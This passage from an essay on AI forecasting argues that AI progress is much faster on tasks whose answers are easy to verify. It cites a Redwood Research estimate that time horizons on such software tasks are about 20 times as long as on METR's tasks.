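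Hilton, who reasoned from which answers can be checked, has also been right about the order so far. But this prediction was much easier, because by the time the essay appeared, AI had already won gold at the Olympiad and Claudius had lost money on tungsten cubes.

Forecasters who use this reasoning may still underestimate its effect. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times as long, and plausibly well over 100 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's. These are all software tasks, so ease of checking, or something closely related to it, can produce a very large gap even within a single field.
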